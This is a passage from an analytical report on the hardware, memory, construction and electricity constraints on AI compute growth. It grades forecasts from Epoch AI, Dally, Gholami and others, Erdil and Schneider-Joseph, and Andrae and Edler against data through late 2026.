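| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | Yes, but slow |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× | Some, if models tolerate more zeros |
| Two chips sold as one | – | 2× | Yes, but each added chip costs silicon and power |

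Dally estimates that the move from 28-nanometre to 4-nanometre manufacturing processes brought a threefold improvement. The names suggest a sevenfold one, but he says they are "a little bit made up".

The largest gain came from using shorter numbers. In 2012 Nvidia's chips did this arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, because they were designed for graphics. The work in a multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers well, and engineers limit the loss of accuracy by giving each small group of numbers its own scale and choosing the range so that a few extreme values don't reduce the precision of the rest. According to Dally, 4-bit numbers treated this way are about as accurate as ordinary 6-bit ones.

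Chips use less energy per operation when each instruction does more arithmetic. A chip uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect its data. If the instruction is a single multiplication and addition, the arithmetic takes only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy is overhead. Nvidia therefore added an instruction that multiplies two small grids of numbers. It does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, and the 30-picojoule overhead occurs only once.

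Neither trick can be repeated for long. The overhead on Nvidia's current chips is about 11%, so removing it entirely would gain little. Numbers can't be shorter than one bit, and by Dally's totals, going from 8 bits to 4 only doubled the gain, whereas each earlier halving had quadrupled it. Without these two tricks, the 5,000-fold gain would have been about 12-fold, or 23% a year, and part of that came from putting two chips in a package and counting them as one. Developers have also taken three to four years to adopt new number formats widely, according to Epoch AI, so a chip's advertised speed at 4 bits overstates what most buyers get at first.

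A faster chip may also cost more, so Epoch AI also measures bit-operations per dollar. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. The 49% yearly improvement since 2023 uses this measure. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 was in 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. It is therefore 37 times better value, which over nine years also works out to 49% a year.

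Computing has kept getting cheaper for AI, but recently at an uneven rate. Value for money rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so the 49% rate comes largely from one change of chip generation. The long comparison with the P100 includes the switch to complex instructions, which won't happen again. Both figures use specification-sheet speeds, which real workloads seldom reach.

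Prices could also fall without any technical progress. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e chip offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Part of that gap comes from Epoch AI's method, which prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay. But part of the price of AI computing is Nvidia's profit, which competition could reduce.

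Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Dally estimates that the compute for a leading training run rose 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2024. If improvements in individual chips account for a factor of 5,000, the remaining factor of 2,000 came from using more chips at once. Using more chips requires manufacturing them and constructing buildings to hold them.

### A year of delay for every tenfold increase

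In 2025, Epoch AI argued that construction would soon slow the growth of compute, because larger projects have longer lead times. Lead time here means the time between planning a project to build a new model and deploying the model. A company that needs little compute can rent it within days. As its needs grow, it must buy chips, then build a data centre, and eventually pay for new chip factories (fabs).

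| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

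On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. The argument also assumes that investors should prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one, because nobody knows what a cluster a thousand times larger would earn. If each step takes longer to build, investors wait longer to see its returns. Epoch AI pointed to Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chip makers met with disbelief.

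At the time, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and Epoch AI believed this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, and expected AI progress to slow as a result.

Five years is a surprisingly long delay for an increase of less than a hundredfold, if each factor of ten adds only one year. In a simple model that might explain it, OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time, the first expansion takes a year, and each one begins only when the last has finished. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each expansion takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. OpenAI needs a little over five expansions to get from $15 billion to $1 trillion, and these take a little over nine years, ending in late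 2034.

If OpenAI instead starts a new expansion every year, without waiting for the last one to finish, the final site takes only about 1.8 years longer to build than the first, so the trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2032. Most of the predicted delay therefore depends on investors waiting for results, and would disappear if they didn't, even if every estimate in the table is right.

Epoch AI acknowledged this weakness. It said that investors might find ways to judge returns before deployment, that companies could apply for permits before they had the money, and that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. It also noted that xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI remained confident about the direction of the effect, and it expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two because companies could give training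 a larger share of their compute.

### What happened by late 2026

So far investors have not waited to see the returns from one site before funding the next. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, well above the forecast's baseline of 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI also expects its data centre capacity to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

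Individual sites have been growing faster too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the largest with over 100,000 chips. The speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The two series measure somewhat different things, but there is no sign of a slowdown. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, one of the forecast's own examples, in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of any site today.

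Developers can build a gigawatt site in about 2.1 years on average, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. These figures can't be compared directly with the lead times in the forecast, because Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun, which leaves out the time a company spends finding land, money and a power connection. Announced dates also slip. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to do so in July, but in November it still described the largest data centres on its dashboard as approaching a gigawatt.

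The target date for the prediction about a trillion-dollar cluster has not yet arrived. The claim that growth would slow "soon" is hard to grade because it gave no date, but growth did not slow in the first year after the claim was made.

Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has slowed, but this gives the forecast little support. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. That drop came before the forecast, and 2023 was exceptional because the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia books sales of its next generation of chips, called Rubin.

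The 2.5-fold rate is about what one would expect from spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, which together give 2.5-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.49).

### Why spending is not compute

A company that triples its spending and gets the full benefit of a 49% improvement in chips ends up with 4.5 times as much compute. OpenAI did roughly this in 2024 and 2025, when the electrical capacity of its data centres tripled each year and their computing power quadrupled. However, rents for AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and after a rise of that size, tripled spending on the same type of chip buys only 2.3 times as much compute.

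Some of the money doesn't go on chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and noted that part of it pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning one.

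Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue. Before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind equivalent sales and recorded only 20% of the revenue. So the fourfold and threefold growth rates in their spending don't measure quite the same thing.

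Computing capacity is also an imperfect measure of how much useful work AI can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the raw computing capacity behind it grew only 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracked only chips would have missed more than a third of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and one who tracks only spending could overestimate or underestimate growth.

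### Growing by taking a larger share

How long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep outgrowing the world's stock of AI chips depends on how large a share of it they already hold. If their compute grows by a factor $g_L$ each year and the world's by $g_W$, their share after $t$ years is

$$s(t) = s_0 \left(\frac{g_L}{g_W}\right)^t$$

where $s_0$ is their share today. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates gave OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million. The world had roughly 16 million in operation, so their combined share was about 18%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works through an example with a share of 20%, in which the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only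 2.5-fold a year, in line with current chip sales, they would need every chip in the world in less than three and a half years. In practice they would run out of room sooner, since Google and Meta want chips for themselves.

A company can also avoid construction delays by taking a larger share of existing capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a finished data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. It is paying up to $15 billion a year, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025 and possibly well above the usual price. A forecast based on lead times can therefore be right about the world's total capacity and still be wrong for years about the leading companies, as long as other owners have capacity to give up.

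Once that capacity runs out, the leading companies can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry does the same. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold annually. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. Even if spending can't grow that fast, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, because flat spending would keep adding chips to the stock for years, and the new chips would be better than the old ones.

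## Memory bandwidth, data movement and the memory shortage

More chips do more work only if data reaches them in time, and for decades arithmetic has sped up much faster than memory. Engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall, and they predicted it long before modern AI.

The computer scientist John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was falling behind processors. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. In their example, one operation in five needs data that isn't in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, so the processor has to fetch it from DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, the processor spends most of its time waiting, and faster arithmetic helps little. Wulf and McKee added that processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but at different rates,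 so the gap between them would also grow exponentially.

The predicted gap between processor and memory speeds did appear, so the memory wall gets an input grade of "real" as a forecast about hardware. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that, over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. That compounds to about 60,000-fold for arithmetic, 100-fold for memory and 30-fold for connections. To stay busy, a processor now has to do about 600 times as much arithmetic on each byte it fetches from memory as it did at the start of that period.

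Warnings about AI in particular came later. In November 2019 Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, said at an event for the company's new AI chips that AI was reaching a breaking point in computing hardware and memory. That claim is too vague to grade. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) was more specific, stating that most AI chips had about 50 megabytes of on-chip memory and that none could hold the parameters of the largest models.

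Gholami and colleagues forecast that limited memory per chip, together with the bandwidth gap, would "soon" make larger models very challenging to train. Between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models had grown 410-fold every two years, while the memory on a chip had only doubled. Training runs have since grown more than twentyfold, from GPT-4 to the largest run now known, so the output grade is "circumvented". Part of the relief came unexpectedly from Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, which uses smaller models and so needs less memory for the same training compute.

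### Why most of a chip can sit idle

A worked example shows how severe the problem is. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, so that the weights fill 70 gigabytes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the figures for Nvidia's H100 chip: it reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and can do $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second. To produce one token for one user, it must read every weight once:

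$$\frac{70 \text{ GB}}{3350 \text{ GB/s}} \approx 21 \text{ ms}$$

The arithmetic takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds. The chip therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and the user gets at most 48 tokens a second.

Now suppose 100 people use the model at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to all 100 conversations, so it produces 100 tokens in the same 21 milliseconds and uses a third of its arithmetic capacity. At about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading, and the chip would be fully used. This is why companies can serve a popular model far more cheaply per user than anyone can run a private copy.

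In practice, this sharing slows each user's answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports test results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced nearly 49,000 tokens a second, but only 32 for each user. Nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds at the lower load, and within 9.2 seconds at the higher one.

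The example so far leaves out each user's conversation. A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one. To avoid reprocessing them each time, the chip stores a set of numbers for every token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token adds about 160,000 numbers, so at 8 bits each, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes.

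An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free, enough for seven such conversations. With seven users, the chip uses about 2% of its arithmetic capacity. A single conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is ordinary for an AI agent working on a large program, wouldn't fit.

More memory would help only up to a point, because users share the model's weights but the chip has to read a separate cache for each user. Even with unlimited memory, an H100 serving 8,000-token conversations could use only about a fifth of its arithmetic capacity, and longer conversations would lower that share.

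*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the usual model of chip speed considers only arithmetic and bandwidth, and so leaves out memory capacity. When a chip runs AI agents, its memory can be so full that it uses neither its arithmetic nor its bandwidth well. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes the same pressure in its tests of agents, where long conversations force operators to move caches out of HBM into ordinary DRAM or onto solid-state disks. Agents also often reuse the same opening text, so operators try to send each request to the machine that already holds the cache for that text.

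### What the workarounds save

Engineers have addressed the problem in several ways. The table shows the main methods applied one at a time to the same 70-billion-parameter model, with 8,000-token conversations.

| Workaround | Without it | With it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM instead of ordinary server memory | About 150 ms per token | 21 ms | Expensive and hard to assemble |
| 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit | 21 ms per token | 10 ms | Some loss of accuracy |
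| A sparse model that uses an eighth of its weights for each token | 21 ms per token | 2.6 ms for a single user | All the weights still need memory |
| 8 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 64 | 10.5 GB per conversation | 1.3 GB | Some loss of accuracy |
| FlashAttention | 128 MB of scores moved for each attention head in each layer | None | Harder to program |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can move data quickly because thousands of short wires join it to the processor. A server processor with twelve channels of ordinary DDR5 memory reads less than half a terabyte a second, about a seventh of the bandwidth of an H100, which uses HBM. The next generation, HBM4, doubles the width of each memory stack's connection to 2,048 bits. Even with HBM, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for Nvidia's eight-chip servers show arithmetic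 speed rising about eightfold from the V100 to the H100, and memory bandwidth less than fourfold.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, reorders the attention calculation. A model compares every token of a prompt with every earlier one, and the obvious method writes the full table of scores to off-chip memory and reads it back. For 8,000 tokens, that is 64 million scores for each attention head, the part of a layer that makes one such comparison. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's own memory and keeps only running totals, so it never stores the full table. The result is the same, apart from rounding.

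Letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values shrinks the cache. In the example, this lets the chip's 10 free gigabytes hold seven conversations, when even one full-size cache would not fit. Operators can also store the cache using fewer bits per number, and assign memory in small pages as a conversation grows instead of reserving room for the longest one possible.

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits speeds it up because the chip reads fewer bytes. Gholami and colleagues report that 4-bit weights have little effect on accuracy when a model is running rather than being trained, and that going below 4 bits is much harder. In the example, 4-bit weights also free 35 gigabytes, which leaves four and a half times as much room for conversations. The chip may still be idle for the same share of the time, though, because if it also does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast, the reading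 time and the arithmetic time both halve.

Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, use only some of their weights for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic and the memory reads needed to serve one user. With many users, the saving in memory reads mostly disappears, because different tokens use different experts and the chip has to fetch nearly all of them. Each expert also handles only a fraction of the users, so if each token uses an eighth of the weights, it takes about 2,400 users instead of 300 to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Sparse models therefore save compute by using more memory, which is worthwhile only while memory is cheap.

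During training, developers can make the opposite exchange. They normally store each layer's intermediate results to adjust the weights later. Gholami and colleagues cite a method that discards most of these results and recalculates them when needed, which cuts their memory use by up to a factor of five but requires 20% more arithmetic.

A few companies avoid HBM. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Groq's chip keeps data in on-chip memory and can move 150 terabytes a second, about 15 times as much as Nvidia's B200. But on-chip memory holds little data and its cells have nearly stopped shrinking, so a large model has to be spread over many of these chips.

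The most common workaround is to connect more chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and need only one copy of the weights, which leaves room for about 430 conversations of 8,000 tokens. That is 54 per chip instead of seven, and it raises the share of their arithmetic capacity in use from 2% to about 16%, if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* collects tests on chips with equal arithmetic speed. In these tests, changing one other part of the system multiplied output by between 1.9 (for more bandwidth) and 19 (for better software).

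### Traffic between chips and the latency wall

Training runs already use far more than eight chips, and connections between chips have improved even more slowly than memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could get before its chips spent too much time waiting for one another.

Developers can divide training by giving chips different text, different slices of each layer, different layers or different experts, and the largest runs combine these methods. Each one creates traffic. Chips that process different text must add up their proposed changes to the weights after every batch. Chips that share a layer must combine partial results inside every layer. Chips that hold different layers work like an assembly line, and at the start of each batch the later ones have nothing to do. With $P$ stages and a batch cut into $m$ pieces, the idle share of a simple assembly line is

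$$\frac{P-1}{P-1+m}$$

With ten pipeline stages and a batch cut into ten pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 90 pieces reduces that to 9%, but each chip must then read its weights 90 times per batch, so memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck again. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time with far fewer pieces, but they need about twice as much memory.

A larger run needs more chips to finish in the same time, so each chip does a smaller piece of the work and spends more of its time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, for three-month runs on H100s, efficiency would start to fall noticeably at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or $7 \times 10^{28}$ for sparse models. The threshold for the older A100 was slightly higher, at $3 \times 10^{28}$, because the H100 had improved more in arithmetic speed than in the speed of its connections.

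Beyond that point developers can still go faster by adding chips, but wastefully: eight times the chips would do about four to five times the work. A harder limit comes from latency, the delay before a result arrives, however little data it contains. We can reproduce it in a few lines. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model of 100 blocks, each with two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and a minimum of 9 microseconds for each. A batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, even with unlimited chips. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion batches, and at 4 million tokens each, that makes $D \approx 8.8 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, $N = D/20$ and the largest possible run is

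$$6ND = 0.3\,D^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is the latency wall. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling gave a range of $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$.

The calculation is very sensitive to batch size, because doubling the batch size doubles $D$ and quadruples the limit. Developers can't enlarge batches freely. A bigger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to adjust the weights, but past a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra precision is worth little. Theory suggests that this size grows with about the sixth root of training compute, while the Chinese company DeepSeek measured something closer to the cube root. If DeepSeek's rate holds for the largest models, the point where efficiency falls moves from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. The forecast can't give a reliable date,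 because changing one poorly known exponent moves it by a factor of more than 100,000.

No known run has come near either threshold. The largest in Epoch AI's database, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a fortieth of the lower threshold. If the leading runs have grown fivefold a year since then, an undisclosed run could now be using about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and the leading runs would reach the lower threshold in late 2027. That is roughly when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected it, so their forecast is "not yet due". They expected the latency wall in the early 2030s.

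Their baseline connected H100s in groups of eight by Nvidia's fastest links, and Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 chips this way. In their simulations, connecting all the chips at that speed would raise the first threshold to $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Training runs may become unaffordable before data movement limits them. They calculated that a run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

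Their model also describes pretraining. In reinforcement learning, more of the training compute goes into decoding, where memory bandwidth is the usual limit.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Workarounds reduce the memory needed for each unit of AI work, but the amount of work has grown faster than those savings. Memory has been in short supply since late 2025. HBM uses the same kind of chips as the DRAM in phones, PCs and servers, and the three big suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had been moving production capacity into HBM.

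TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports Counterpoint Research figures for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%, so the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold. Manufacturers know how to make more DRAM, but they need new factories, which take years to build.

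HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which do much of their work, such as running programs, on ordinary server processors with ordinary memory.

Makers of consumer devices could not get enough memory, and shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7% across all of 2026, and reports that Apple cut component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro after raising its starting prices by $100. Samsung made a record profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, mostly from memory, while its phone division made a loss.

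Memory prices explain why phone makers gave way to AI chip buyers. According to Counterpoint, DRAM used to cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now costs about $2. At those prices, the 12 gigabytes of memory in a good phone have gone from about $24 to $192, a large part of the phone's price. HBM4 is heading towards $4 per gigabit, so the 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's Rubin chip would cost about $9,200. But AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and their buyers expect to earn the money back.

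Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by about two years:

- Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese memory maker Team Group, expects the worst stretch to last until mid-2027, and supply to match demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.
- SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.
- Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that such arrivals have ended every previous memory boom.

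All of these forecasts are "not yet due". The later dates should be treated with some caution because Chen and SK Hynix sell memory, and they benefit when customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity after the shortage.

### Whether the shortage slowed AI

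The world's capacity to run AI models grew faster than the total arithmetic speed of its chips, which suggests that the memory shortage did not hold AI back badly. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by their memory and their connections to other chips as well as their arithmetic, with one Nvidia GB300 as the unit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

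Newer systems can run more coding agents per megawatt of power, probably because they have more memory and better connections. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures this by replaying recorded agent sessions and counting how many a system can run at once. Forkast reports that a rack of 72 GB300 chips supported about 91,500 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as Nvidia's older H200. A system with eight AMD chips supported about 3,600, but Artificial Analysis set up that system itself, so AMD may be able to do better.

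Chip shipments also kept growing, and models kept improving. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, with twice the total computing power, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

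Memory supply therefore gets an input grade of "real" and, so far, an output grade of "circumvented". Even so, capacity might have grown more than 4.6-fold without the shortage, and many of the chips installed in 2026 probably carried memory that their makers had ordered before prices jumped. AI companies also pay more for the servers their agents run on, and they pass some of that on to users through higher prices and tighter usage limits. The harm to the phone and PC markets is much clearer.

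Some people had identified memory as a constraint before the shortage. In 2024 Epoch AI's scaling study identified HBM production and advanced packaging, the step that joins HBM to the processor, as the limits on AI chip output at the time. It expected planned expansions to be enough for about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* also reports that packaging and HBM supply have repeatedly limited production. Both focused on the right industry, but a forecaster who tracked only HBM would have missed the surge in demand for ordinary DRAM.

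AI companies got the memory they needed in 2026 largely by outbidding other buyers, and that can't continue for long. Chen says AI servers and business customers already take most of the world's DRAM. If AI's share is above half, buying all the rest would less than double its supply, and total shipments are growing by only about 4% a year. Until the new factories open, most further growth will have to come from doing more with each gigabyte, which makes 2027 a harder test of the memory wall than 2026 was.

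## Electricity supply

Long before anyone built a gigawatt data centre, people predicted that computers would overwhelm the power grid. The best-known early forecasts of their electricity use were far too high.

### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming" in Forbes. Mills and Lovins (1999) reprinted it in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, a record of the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills claimed that creating, packaging, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes their estimates that at least 100 million machines on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8% of US demand, and that computers that weren't online raised the share to 13%. Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to expect half of the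 grid to be powering the digital economy within ten years.

Dividing their first two numbers gives 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year per machine, or a steady 330 watts, which is too high because most of these machines were ordinary PCs. In December 1999, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced the assumptions with measured data in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, which cut the total to about one-eighth. The laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting* page put all the office equipment in the country at about 2% of electricity use.

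The claim kept spreading after the correction. Bryce reported in Interactive Week that George W. Bush used the 8% figure in a campaign speech in Michigan the following September. According to RMI's introduction to the *Exchanges*, Mills had prepared the underlying paper for a group with coal-industry funding. In a presentation on past forecasts, NASEO (2026), an association of US state energy officials, compared the prediction that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity with the result for 2010, when data centres used about 2% of US electricity. The digital economy also includes PCs and networks, so the forecast was too high by somewhat less than a factor of 25.

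Andrae and Edler (2015), of the Chinese company Huawei's Swedish branch, made a more careful forecast in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. They started from the electricity that data centres used in 2010 and updated it each year:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t \times \frac{T_{t+1}}{T_t} \times (1 - e)$$

Here $E$ is electricity use, $T$ is data traffic and $e$ is the yearly improvement in efficiency. In their middle scenario, traffic grows 76-fold between 2010 and 2030. Efficiency improves by 10% a year until 2021 and by 5% after that, because they expected Moore's law to fade. These gains cut electricity per unit of traffic to about a fifth, so total use grows about 15-fold from 196 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours). IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives the 2030 total as 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of the world's electricity.

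Across the three scenarios, data centres use 3 to 13% of world electricity in 2030, up from 1% in 2010. In the worst case, communication technology as a whole, including networks, televisions and phones, uses 51%. Andrae and Edler called their worst case for data centres "exorbitant" and thought economics would probably prevent it.

### Why demand stayed flat, and why it stopped

In *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet and four colleagues estimated the electricity use of the world's data centres by counting their equipment and adding up what it used, instead of multiplying traffic by an assumed efficiency. Koomey (2020), one of the five, summarised the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, although the number of compute instances (servers, including those that run as software on a shared machine) had risen 6.5-fold.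 Andrae and Edler's middle scenario implies about 480 TWh for 2018 if its traffic growth is spread evenly over the twenty years. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) also notes the stark contrast between the new results and earlier estimates based on extrapolation.

Masanet's figures imply that electricity per compute instance fell about 20% a year, faster than in Andrae and Edler's best case. New servers and disks did the same work with less power. Operators ran several virtual servers on each physical one, so fewer machines sat idle. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to very large data centres with efficient cooling. An older site may use another 0.6 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, while the best large sites use 0.1 to 0.2.

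A company can make the last two changes only once. When overheads are down to 0.1, eliminating them would save just 9%. Chips' operations per watt are still improving by 28% a year, according to Epoch AI, about as fast as the efficiency of data centres as a whole improved in the 2010s. Compute instances grew only about 1.26-fold a year then, so efficiency could nearly keep up. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year.

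Better software hasn't closed the gap either. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But users are moving to video generation, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

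Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Their consumption grew 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, the bottom of Andrae and Edler's range. If that happens, their best case will have been about right, but partly because of an AI boom their model didn't include. Andrae has since lowered his predictions. People were still quoting the old figures out of context in 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*.

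### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In its August 2024 scaling study, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could get by 2030. For power, it projected the supply from utilities' plans and independent forecasts, estimated the share that one developer could obtain, and converted that share into FLOP. It treated chips similarly and estimated data and latency separately. It gave each input a range and drew combinations at random, linking some inputs because, for example, developers who are short of chips would probably train for longer.

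| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | – | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

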